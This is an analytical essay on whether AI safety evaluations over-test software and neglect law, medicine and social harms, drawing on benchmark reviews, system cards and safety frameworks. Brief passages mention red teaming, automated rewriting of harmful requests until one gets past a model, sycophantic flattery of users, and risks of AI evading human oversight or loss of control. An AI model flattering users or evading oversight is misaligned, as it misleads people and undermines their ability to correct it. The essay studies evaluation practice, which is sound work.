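# Do AI safety evaluations favour the fields their developers know best?

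## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell general-purpose AI models that answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks on a computer. People use the same model to fix code, read a contract, ask about a rash or talk through a divorce. The companies test each model for danger before and after release, and outside researchers run their own tests. Critics suspect that these tests concentrate on software and related technical subjects because the people who build AI models know those subjects best, and that law, medicine and social life get too little attention as a result. The suspicion seems plausible, but it combines several claims, and much of the evidence is relevant to only one of them.

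### The tests and who makes them

A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether an AI model can cause harm or tends to cause it. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes open-ended probing from directed tests, in which someone picks a risk, decides what to count as a measure of it, and counts it. Familiarity with a field could influence which risk they pick.

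Most directed tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way so that anyone can compare models. Universities, companies and non-profit groups all write them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that people in the industry usually mean benchmarks when they say "evals", though an evaluation can be much more than that. A benchmark finds only the failures its writers thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classed 170 as tests for known risks with predetermined triggers.

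Red teaming is a less scripted alternative in which people or programs try to make a model fail or cause harm so that the developer can find its faults. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal teams of company staff from external teams, which may include academics, specialist firms and individual experts. A red team's findings often become automated tests later, so gaps in the team's knowledge can carry over into those tests.

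The developer then publishes a system card, which accompanies the model and describes its tests and their results. System cards are the main public record, and the developer decides what goes into them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classes 68% as internal, or first-party, meaning that the model's own developer ran them. Tests by anyone else are third-party. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), third parties have usually worked from outside, without access to the developer's live internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four groups that will now work from inside: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four are technical AI research organisations, so third-party testers can come from the same field as the developer.

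### Three claims in one

The claim is that safety evaluations give too much attention to the fields their developers know best and too little to others, and that the developers' knowledge causes this imbalance. "Attention" can refer to the subject matter of the test items, the kinds of harm tested for, or the expertise of the people who write and grade the tests.

A benchmark can count against the claim when judged by its subject, but less clearly when judged by how it was graded. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark from mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. Its subject is far from software, and the harm is a poor answer to a vulnerable user. However, a language model graded the responses, and its grades exactly matched expert judgement on 77% of a sample of 30. The benchmark is therefore weaker evidence against the claim than its subject alone would suggest, because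 clinicians did not do the grading.

Harms also need to be divided into misuse and reliance. Misuse harm occurs when someone deliberately uses a model to hurt others. Reliance harm occurs when someone trusts a model's wrong or unsuitable answer and they, or someone in their care, are harmed as a result. Much of the worry about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's good, is about reliance. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that red teams in the natural sciences consider both kinds of harm, asking where a model's abilities change what an attacker could do and where its limitations pose risks if people rely on it when the stakes are high.

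A higher test score indicates more risk from misuse but less from reliance. A model that knows a lot of chemistry is more dangerous when a poisoner uses it, but less dangerous to someone asking which cleaning products they can safely mix. A developer can test chemistry exhaustively for misuse and still learn little about the risk to the person asking about cleaning products. Reliance is also harder to study before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that some failures, such as an AI agent's reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

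Capability tests and safety tests differ in a similar way. A capability benchmark measures how well a model performs, and the score alone isn't enough to judge harm. Yu and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which beats the much older GPT-2 on knowledge and coherence but may be less safe because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. So a field can have many capability tests and few safety tests. Ten thousand bar-exam questions would measure how often a model gets the law right, but not what happens to a tenant who believes a wrong answer and misses a court date.

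In some fields, testing a model's skill is nearly the same as testing how dangerous it is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it can find new security holes in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. Legal skill has no comparable threshold, so counts of capability benchmarks are a better guide to safety testing in computer security than in law.

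### What "covered" means

Suppose a developer runs a suite of 1,000 items, of which 900 are on code, 50 on medicine and 50 on law. There are at least two standard ways to decide whether the suite covers law.

- Breadth = fields with at least one item ÷ fields on the list
- Share = items in one field ÷ all items

If the list has only these three fields, breadth is 100%, and law's share is 5%. Both figures are correct, so a company could quote the first and its critic the second. Breadth also depends on who drew up the list. The US government's O\*NET catalogue sorts occupations into 23 job families, and the same suite touches 3 of them, so its breadth on that list is 13%. The two measures also differ in practice. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 benchmarks for AI agents together touched 56.5% of work domains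 but gave legal work 0.3% of their items.

Share is also a flawed measure. If the developer adds 9,000 more coding items, law's share falls from 5% to 0.5%, even though law is tested as much as before. For safety purposes, the number of items may matter more, because it limits what we can conclude when a model passes all of them. A model that passes all 50 law items could still fail about 6% of similar questions, compared with about 0.3% for a model that passes all 900 coding items. These figures are the usual 95% upper bounds, roughly 3 divided by the number of items.

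Even a sizeable set of test items may cover only a small part of a field. Fifty law items, for example, could all concern American contract law. Rauh and colleagues collected evaluations published up to December 2023 and found 95 on toxic content and the misrepresentation of groups. Of those, 23% measured bias by checking which occupations a model associates with men and which with women. Age, religion and disability received far less attention.

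### Too little compared with what?

Whether 5% of a benchmark is too little for a field depends on what that share is compared with. Employment is the easiest standard to use, because governments publish the figures. Wang and colleagues compare each field's share of benchmark items with its share of American jobs, and separately with its wage bill (salary times number of workers). Computing and mathematics account for 7.6% of jobs, so a 90% share of a test suite looks far too large by the first measure. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, instead uses a proxy for economic output, and *JobBench* (2026) selects occupations partly by which duties workers say they would like to hand over.

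All of these measure how useful an AI model might be for paid work, not where it might hurt someone. Employment figures for the legal profession, for example, don't include people who can't afford a lawyer and ask a chatbot instead.

Actual use comes closer, and expected harm closer still:

expected harm = number of uses × rate of failure × severity of a failure

Yu and colleagues show how much the first factor can matter. They took the share of harmful benchmark requests that Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, did not refuse, and multiplied it by how common such requests were in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused similar shares of requests for sexual content (81%) and requests involving violence or extremism (85%), but sexual requests made up 5.93% of real conversations and violent ones 0.79%. The products are about 1.15% and 0.12%, so users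 would meet the sexual content roughly ten times as often. The authors warn that WildChat is not a representative sample, but the gap is large enough that some error in these frequencies would not close it.

Severity is harder to measure. For copyright, Yu and colleagues estimated it in money. They multiplied a 0.6% failure rate by rough figures for how often users try such requests, how often rights holders sue and what courts award, and got an expected liability of around $10,000 a year for a medium-sized service. No such prices exist for bad medical advice or a damaged friendship. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in their review distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

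These measures can give opposite results. Legal workers hold far fewer than one job in twenty, so the imaginary suite tests law too much relative to employment, though it may well test law too little relative to use or expected harm. Biological weapons employ almost nobody and come up in few conversations, yet one successful attack could kill a great many people. Expected harm is the right measure for a claim about safety, but it has the weakest data. A gap measured by employment is only a reason to look for a gap in safety.

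### Five explanations

Suppose the pattern is uneven by any reasonable yardstick. Familiarity is one possible cause among several.

| Explanation | Predicts heavy testing of | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity to staff | Subjects in which the developer's staff trained or worked | Heavy testing of a subject staff did not know, or neglect of one they know well |
| Ease of automatic grading | Tasks whose answers a program can check, in any subject | Large spending on tests that only human experts can grade |
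| Severity of the worst outcome | Subjects where one failure could kill many people | Thorough tests for mild harms while graver ones go without |
| Commercial demand | Subjects in which customers pay for the model | Heavy testing where the company has nothing to sell |
| Legal or reputational pressure | Harms that a law names or that have made headlines | Testing that began before any law, lawsuit or scandal |

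All five explanations predict many safety evaluations about software. Engineers know the field, programs can grade the answers, a cyberattack can do enormous damage, programmers pay for coding tools, and a hacking incident draws regulators and reporters. Finding many software evaluations is therefore not evidence for familiarity over the other four explanations.

There is little direct evidence that familiarity with a field affects what developers test. Rauh and colleagues write that automated benchmarks are "familiar to and favored by AI practitioners", but they mean familiarity with a method, which can also be applied to fields such as nursing. Ahmad and colleagues say that internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test because they know the earlier results and the model's expected abilities. This gives staff the opportunity to favour their own subjects but doesn't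 show that they do.

Wang and colleagues prefer the grading explanation. They attribute the skew in agent benchmarks to "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers favour work that is easy to describe and verify. Code that must pass tests is the standard example of a checkable task, one that a program can grade automatically and reliably. Grading free-form advice usually requires a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts. Wang and colleagues' inference is reasonable, but it rests on how the benchmarks are distributed across fields. Software is both checkable and familiar to developers, so the distribution alone is not enough to tell which property explains the skew.

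Developers themselves tend to cite severity. Each of the largest has a safety framework, a published policy that names the severe risks it tracks and what it will do at given levels of capability. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets five conditions for tracking a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A grave risk that nobody can measure fails this test, and so does a slow harm that people can reverse. The stated rule thus mixes severity with ease of measurement, and no one can tell from the rule alone which of them kept a given risk off the list. (OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.)

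Some people who work for developers have described commercial and legal motives for running evaluations. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) includes interviews with ten people from companies and non-profit groups that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" on which companies would rather report nothing. The paper's own count fits the second account, since developers' reporting of energy use and emissions fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers know their own electricity use better than any outsider does, so in this case they reported less about a subject they know well. This evidence concerns disclosure rather than testing, though, and ten interviews about social impact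 are little guide to evaluations in medicine or law.

OpenAI's handling of persuasion also suggests that factors other than staff expertise can affect which risks a developer covers. In April 2025 the company stopped specifically evaluating how persuasive its models were, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), although recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that area. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, lists harmful manipulation. The company presents the document as an account of how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. Staff knowledge of persuasion presumably did not disappear and then return, so the law is a likelier explanation for the change, though the company may simply have changed its mind about the risk.

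### Observations that would separate them

The most useful cases are those where the explanations predict different results. If developers test a field heavily even though their staff did not know it at first, that would count against the familiarity explanation. Biological weapons may be such a field. If a company hired biologists because it had already decided to test for biological risk, their expertise cannot have caused that decision.

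Comparisons within one field help because they hold familiarity roughly constant. For example, engineers may test whether a model can break into a server but never whether its advice leaves a beginner with an insecure website. They know both subjects, so something else must explain the gap, perhaps the severity of the harm. Two unfamiliar fields can be compared in the same way. Most software engineers know little about either medicine or law, so if one gets much more testing than the other, unfamiliarity cannot explain the difference.

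Dates can also help tell the causes apart. A burst of tests soon after a lawsuit suggests legal pressure, and a burst after someone invents a cheap way to grade free-form answers suggests that ease of grading matters. Sometimes two causes will coincide. Illinois's SB 315, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes it, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess "the potential for catastrophic risks", so legal pressure and the severity of the harm now both encourage testing for those risks.

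University benchmarks can partly test the commercial and legal explanations, because the people who write them do not sell the model and will not be sued over it. If these benchmarks lean towards software as strongly as the companies' own tests, sales and lawsuits are less likely to be the main cause. The comparison would still not separate the effect of familiarity from that of ease of grading, because most people who write AI benchmarks at universities are computer scientists too.

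## Which fields public benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks are the easiest place to look for a tilt towards software, because anyone can read and count the tasks. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford University counted the tasks in benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using a browser, a desktop or other software. They found a large tilt towards computing. However, these benchmarks test capability rather than safety, and the figures for small fields such as law rest on very few tasks. Other researchers have reviewed safety benchmarks, but they sorted them by kind of risk, so it is hard to tell from their results which fields the benchmarks cover.

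### Counting tasks by field

The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. Wang and colleagues included a benchmark if the agent acts in an environment that responds to it and at least some of the tasks resemble paid work. Eight of the 43 test software or machine-learning engineering, eleven test the use of websites and phone apps, and none specialises in law or medicine.

The benchmarks differ widely in size. The Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, contributes nine tasks, while ColBench, in which an agent programs and designs with a simulated partner, has 20,020. To save money, the researchers drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five and stopped when further batches added almost no new fields or skills. They usually took about 300 tasks from a large benchmark and all of a small one, for a total of 10,288. The three largest benchmarks hold 68% of all the tasks but supply only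 14% of the sample. Their smaller share seems sensible, because 12,000 similar errands in a simulated web shop don't represent forty times the testing effort of 300.

A small sample can miss rare fields. If 1% of a benchmark's tasks are legal, a random sample of 300 has about a one in twenty chance of containing none of them. If 0.1% are legal, the chance is about three in four. The researchers checked their stopping rule by shuffling the tasks 500 times and got stable results, but they shuffled only the tasks they had already sampled, so the check couldn't reveal fields that appeared only in the rest.

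OpenAI's GPT-5 was then given each task description along with the O\*NET categories, and it listed every kind of work the task involved. A task could count under several fields, and 77.1% did, which is presumably why the 10,288 sampled tasks became 19,179 examples in the results. The percentages in the paper are shares of these 19,179 matches between a task and a field.

| Field | Share of matches | Approximate number | Share of the field's work that is digital |
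|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.4% | 269 | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 134 | 71% |
| Law | 0.3% | 58 | 70% |

The last column shows whether each field's work is mostly digital. Wang and colleagues had a language model label the duties of each occupation as digital or physical, and these three fields came out as mostly digital. Software agents could in principle do much of this work, so the benchmarks can't be leaving it out because it is physical, which would explain a lack of computer-based tests for a field like roofing.

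Computing, by contrast, has the most matches. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, in which the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI summarises the study, reports 8,622 matches for computing and mathematics (45% of the total) and 3,186 for office and administrative support (17%). The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* describes agent development as aimed almost exclusively at computing and mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with a 45% share. But if GPT-5 counted each task at most once per field, 8,622 matches would mean that about 84% of the sampled tasks had a computing label, usually alongside another one.

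A computing label may reflect the tool an agent uses rather than the subject of its task. An agent that books a meeting or fills a shopping basket is using a computer, but the subject of the task is office work or shopping. The researchers found that people and the model sometimes disagreed about such cases. One example was a request to build a music recommendation system, which could count as media because of its content or as computing because someone has to program it. Some of the 45% probably reflects agents working through software, though the eight benchmarks about engineering mean that a good part of it is certainly programming.

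Wang and colleagues put computing and mathematics at 7.6% of US employment, and their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, puts the other 92.4% of human employment in other fields. Most likely the 7.6% is a share of digital work only, and the share of all jobs is nearer 3.4%. The DeepLearning.AI summary gives the number of workers as 5.2 million, which is 7.6% of about 68 million, but the United States has more than 150 million jobs. Computing is then heavily overrepresented on either basis, by about six times relative to digital work and thirteen times relative to all work.

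The range of fields covered is slightly better than these shares suggest. The paper reports that all 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of fields, which corresponds to 13 of O\*NET's 23 job families. Every other field-coverage figure in its table is also a multiple of one twenty-third, so ten families seem to have had no tasks. SWE-bench, a well-known set of real software bugs, counts as covering three families, so it takes very little for a family to count as covered.

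### How solid the figures for small fields are

Critics are most likely to quote the legal share of 0.3%, which comes from about 58 matches. Because the share is rounded, the count could be anywhere from 48 to 67. Some of these tasks may be only partly about law, since most tasks had more than one label.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. The DeepLearning.AI summary gives 676 examples for management, which would be 3.5% of the total, not 1.4%. It isn't clear which figure is right. If the legal share were too low by the same factor, law would have about 145 examples, or 0.8% of the total. That would still be a very small share, but the data don't support a figure as precise as "0.3%".

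The human checks can't show whether the model labels legal tasks correctly, because they would include too few of them. According to the main text, two people reviewed 90 randomly chosen examples and agreed with the model on 90.9% of the fields and 89.3% of the skills. This is good evidence that the model sorts typical tasks correctly, but only about one sampled task in 180 had a legal label, so 90 random examples would include half a legal task on average. An appendix describes a larger check, in which three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark, and reports agreement of 92% and 93%. Even that check would include only about five legal tasks.

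Errors in matching tasks to other fields could affect the figure for law more than errors within law. If about 9% of all matches were wrong, that would be roughly 1,700 matches, thirty times the total for law. Wrongly moving a few dozen tasks into or out of law could halve or double its figure. The 45% for computing is much more reliable, because no plausible number of mistakes would make it small.

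The choice of benchmarks has an even larger effect. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*, from September 2025, describes MedAgentBench, which tests whether agents can perform tasks such as ordering medication in a simulated patient-record system. MedAgentBench seems to meet both of Wang and colleagues' conditions and came out months before their paper, but it isn't among their 43 benchmarks. Their list has no medical benchmark, so any healthcare tasks in the count must come from general collections. A low count for healthcare would partly reflect this omission.

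Adding a single benchmark could have greatly changed the share of a field with few tasks in Wang and colleagues' results. If they had included one legal benchmark and sampled their usual 300 tasks from it, law's share would have risen from 0.3% to about 1.8%, while computing's share would hardly have changed. More specialised benchmarks have appeared since. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, 2026) introduced 54 healthcare tasks in June, and by October the survey *Work Agents* (2026) was citing a legal research benchmark from the testing company Vals AI. Wang and colleagues' shares are therefore best read as describing the well-known agent benchmarks up to early 2026.

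### Exams, skills and difficulty

The study also leaves out ordinary question-and-answer tests, because a model that picks one of four options isn't acting as an agent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many fields that look neglected in their count already have strong coverage in such tests.

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) found that all five large developers it examined had reported results on MMLU. Professional law is the biggest subject, with 1,534 of the 14,042 test questions, or about 11%. The four subjects on computer science, computer security and machine learning have 412 questions between them, or about 3%. Someone who counted only MMLU questions would therefore conclude that AI researchers had neglected computing in favour of law.

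Public benchmarks as a whole cover the professions less well than MMLU does. Prandi and colleagues listed 23 benchmarks that appeared in the developers' public documents. Three test programming, one tests medicine and none is specifically about law. HumanEval, a programming test, appeared in the documents of four of the five developers, while MedQA, the medical test, appeared only in Microsoft's.

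Wang and colleagues also matched each agent benchmark task to 41 skills that occur across occupations. Together the benchmarks touched about 85% of these skills, but the tasks cluster in two, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers". The researchers estimated each skill's importance to the workforce by multiplying the number of workers in each job by the skill's importance there, and these two made up 3.1% and 2.4% of the total. The benchmarks rarely test dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. According to The Decoder, some skills, such as guiding and motivating subordinates, had no tasks.

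This is more relevant to the worry that developers neglect social life than the shares for law or management are. Nearly every field requires social skills, but a benchmark could include every profession on the list and still never require an agent to calm an angry customer or notice that a client has misunderstood. Two of the 43 benchmarks, Sotopia and STSS, specifically test social behaviour. Such tests can be broad, since Sotopia alone touches nine job families and nearly half of the skills.

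Task difficulty also varies between fields. Wang and colleagues split recordings of agents at work into small steps, each with its own goal, and measured a task's complexity by the number of steps. Their examples range from one step, for finding a menu in an online dictionary, to fourteen, for implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm. In fields other than computing, business and office work, most tasks had six steps or fewer. The thinly covered fields therefore tend to have easier tasks as well as fewer of them, so a good score in those fields is weaker evidence that an agent can do the job.

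### Familiarity or ease of grading

Methodological convenience, the explanation Wang and colleagues give, fits some of their results better than familiarity does. Few AI researchers have worked as clerks, but office and administrative support gets 17% of the matches, perhaps because a program can check whether an agent updated the right row of a spreadsheet. Management gets between 1.4% and 3.5%, although every laboratory has managers. Good management is hard to grade automatically, and its results may take months to appear.

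MMLU is a stronger test of whether developers favour the fields they know. It was built mostly by computer scientists, yet law is its largest subject. Law schools and bar examiners had already produced large numbers of questions with known answers, so the developers didn't need to be lawyers to use them. An unfamiliar field got plenty of attention once its questions were easy to grade. Agent benchmarks would probably cover law more too if someone supplied thousands of realistic legal tasks with an answer key.

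Neither explanation fits architecture and engineering well. Many people in AI have some engineering training, and a program can check at least some engineering calculations, yet the field gets 0.7%. Perhaps engineering software is expensive and difficult to connect to an agent. Commercial demand may also matter, since programmers were early and enthusiastic buyers of AI agents. With only a handful of fields to compare, it's easy to find an explanation that fits each one, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than they might seem.

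The best counterexample among the 43 benchmarks is GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses, to write tasks based on their own work. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the model's output with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. By Wang and colleagues' count, GDPval's 220 public tasks touch 11 of the 23 job families, tied for the most of any benchmark, and 24 of the 41 skills, more than any other benchmark.

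GDPval is evidence against a strong version of either explanation. It covers 44 occupations, more than OpenAI's staff know well, and its grading is far from automatic because professionals compare long documents. Tejal Patwardhan, GDPval's first author, had earlier worked on MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, and SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs. OpenAI started with the fields its staff knew and soon moved on to others by hiring people who knew them. Familiarity may therefore affect which fields a developer tests first without preventing it from testing others.

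OpenAI has a clear commercial motive for this coverage, since it would like to sell its models to all 44 occupations. That commercial focus also limits what GDPval can show about safety. Its graders judged only the quality of the work, so a dull legal memo and one that would lose the client a house could both count simply as losses. The public set also has only five tasks per occupation. By the same 95% bound as before, a model that did well on all five legal tasks could still fail about 45% of similar ones.

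Familiarity can also be a good reason to test something. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, took tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

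Epoch AI's staff knew these tasks well, but the tasks were hard to grade automatically, a combination that software benchmarks can't provide. Because the staff do this kind of research themselves, they could tell when a model had relied on a first attempt or missed the important finding. They also found a difference between two models that didn't show up in the benchmark index. If that is typical, people will tend to produce better tests in the fields they know, and equally good tests of law or nursing will require lawyers and nurses to write and grade them. However, Epoch AI doesn't develop these models, and it was measuring the quality of their work, not harm.

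### What people use AI models for

A heavy emphasis on programming is easier to defend for agents, because people use them largely to program. The Decoder cites an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, in which software development made up nearly 50% of the tool calls that agents made through the company's public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or opening a file. Other industries had a few percent each. Computing's share of the benchmark matches, 45%, is almost the same as software development's share of tool calls.

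Programming makes up a much smaller share of chatbot use than of agent use. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages from consumer accounts. Most of the rest was practical advice, looking for information, and writing. If a developer wrote 1,000 test items in proportion to use, software would get nearly 500 based on Anthropic's figure for agents and 42 based on the figure for ChatGPT.

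The two numbers aren't directly comparable. A coding agent may make dozens of tool calls to fix one bug, while a person who asks about a rash may send a single message, so counting tool calls makes coding look more important than counting people or problems would. The companies' customers also differ, and the ChatGPT figure is from 2025 and may have changed. Still, a tenfold gap is large enough to suggest that the same set of tests could be reasonable for an agent that companies use to write software but badly unbalanced for a chatbot that the public uses for advice.

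Usage is also partly a result of testing. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks influence what developers train agents to do. If agents are good at programming because developers had good programming tests to train against, people will use them for programming, and the usage figures will seem to justify the tests. People won't give many legal jobs to an agent that does them unreliably, so low use is poor evidence of how much they would like to use agents for legal work. Low use in law is therefore a weak reason not to test legal work, even though high use in coding is a good reason to test coding thoroughly.

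### Reviews of safety benchmarks

The evidence so far concerns how well models perform rather than how safe they are. None of the reviews that cover safety directly sorts tests by field.

Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations in 2024 and identified three gaps. Few evaluations covered images, audio or video. Several ethical and social risks had no evaluations. Most evaluations examined the model alone, without the people and circumstances around it. The third gap is the most relevant to law, medicine and personal advice, where the harm depends on how someone, such as a frightened patient, understands the answer and acts on it.

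The review predates most current models, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Still, it shows that researchers at a large developer knew social risks were neglected and wrote about it publicly. Lack of awareness is therefore not a good explanation for any gaps that remained at that company, but a lack of expertise or convenient methods could be.

Prandi and colleagues asked whether common benchmarks would help a company comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act's code of practice lists things a dangerous model might be able to do, such as carry out cyberattacks, and things it might tend to do, such as make up facts. The researchers took six benchmarks, with 194,955 questions in total, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each question with the items on the list that it tested. A question could have more than one label.

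On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for made-up facts, 31.2% for unreliable performance and 17.2% for discriminatory bias. In the whole collection, 31 questions were about offensive hacking and 17 were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. No questions were about evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

The benchmarks studied contain 56,249 questions on social bias and 31 on hacking. This comparison isn't a fair test of whether developers' expertise determines what benchmarks cover, although it appears to count against the idea. The researchers excluded benchmarks of coding and mathematics because these have little direct bearing on the risks in the code. They also looked only at widely reported public benchmarks, and they note that companies run more specialised and often confidential evaluations. A single benchmark,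 BBQ, which was written to detect social bias, supplied 96.4% of the questions on that subject, and without it bias would look neglected too.

Some of the totals are also misleading. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions in MMLU, the exact number in its full public download. This includes 99,842 practice questions borrowed from older tests, mostly of reading and science, that don't count towards a model's score. These practice questions make up just over half of the 194,955 questions in the study, so its overall percentages are less reliable than its finding about hacking. That finding would hold without them, since even if all 29 of the hacking questions attributed to MMLU were in the scored part, they would be about 0.2% of it.

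Another result looks like a labelling mistake. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic problems, as tests of a tendency to use abilities harmfully, and the same number as tests for made-up facts. A hard question about algebra or ancient languages reveals almost nothing about whether a model tends to cause harm. Yet the harmful-use label accounts for more than half of the 3,396 questions the study counts as relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Human experts had checked the method on 597 questions and found good agreement, but a sample of that size is weak evidence about categories that contain only a few dozen questions, just as the check of 90 tasks is weak evidence about law.

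Prandi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to past concerns about AI and to methodological convenience, which Wang and colleagues also cite. Neither team asked the people who wrote the benchmarks why they chose their subjects, which would be a more direct way to find out whether familiarity played a part.

The review by Yu and colleagues is the most recent of the three and covers the most benchmarks designed for safety. It sorts 210 of them by how well people understood the risk in advance. Of these, 170 test for known risks, and 33 search for new forms of a known risk, for example by automatically rewriting harmful requests until one gets through. Five test for problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but that safety tests usually omit, including worse results for vulnerable groups. Only two were designed in a way that could reveal entirely unexpected behaviour.

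These categories don't separate benchmarks by field. The 170 would include fixed lists of both dangerous chemistry requests and bad medical questions, and the review doesn't show how many of each there are. But the pattern probably puts some fields at a disadvantage. It's easy to write a fixed prompt when the harm is visible in the answer itself, as with an insult or a recipe for poison. In law or medicine, an answer can be correct for one person and harmful for another, depending on where they live or what other drugs they are taking. A test for that has to include the person's circumstances, and someone has to know which ones matter.

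Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) explicitly specify which risks they cover. Researchers would therefore have to label the individual items by field, as Wang and colleagues did for agents, to find the missing figure for how much of safety testing concerns law or medicine. They would also need enough specialists to check the small categories properly.

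## What AI companies report testing when they release a model

Companies' documents also describe safety testing, but only the part they choose to publish. Recent system cards contain more tests of personal and social harm than critics might expect. Safety frameworks cover a much narrower range of harms, and none of those compared below tracks bad medical or legal advice.

### The risks that frameworks track

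Companies wrote their frameworks to prevent catastrophes, so their lists of risks are short. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of the company's framework, dated from May 2024 to April 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) divides its safety tests into malicious use and loss of control, then adds assessments of weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation under xAI's own framework. The European Union's code of practice, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, specifies four risks that every signatory must assess.

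| Risk | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025) | xAI (April 2026) | EU code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | Biological and chemical only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Not listed | As part of loss of control |
| Loss of human control | Under study, not tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
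| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These lists match the severity of possible harms better than they match what developers know best. Few AI engineers know much about pathogens, yet biological weapons are on all four lists. Two of the three companies track AI research, the field their staff know best, but they would have reason to track it anyway because a model that could improve itself would be dangerous. Independent experts, rather than company staff, drew up the EU's list, and it largely matches the companies' lists. This is limited evidence against a bias towards familiar fields, because many of those experts are AI researchers too.

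Manipulation is the only plainly social risk in the table. The EU code defines it in terms of changing the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This mostly covers misuse, such as a propaganda campaign, and effects on a very large scale. It probably excludes harm to individuals who come to rely on a chatbot, such as a lonely person who trusts it because it flatters them.

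The dates suggest that the law helped put manipulation on the lists. Google DeepMind added it in version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the EU published its code. Google and xAI signed the code's safety chapter. OpenAI's document for regulators also covers manipulation again, which fits this explanation. However, Google's researchers had studied manipulation before the code existed, so the law may only have sped up a change they already wanted.

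A list drawn up in advance also limits what a company will notice later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The median score for risk identification overall was 16%, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would reach 47%. The scores cover written commitments, so a company that searches widely without promising to do so would get no credit. Still, there is no obvious way for a harm that develops slowly in ordinary conversations to be added to most of these lists.

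### What one system card tests

System cards cover much more than the frameworks require. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, describes tests of self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance alongside tests of hacking and biology. The balance between the two groups depends heavily on how one counts.

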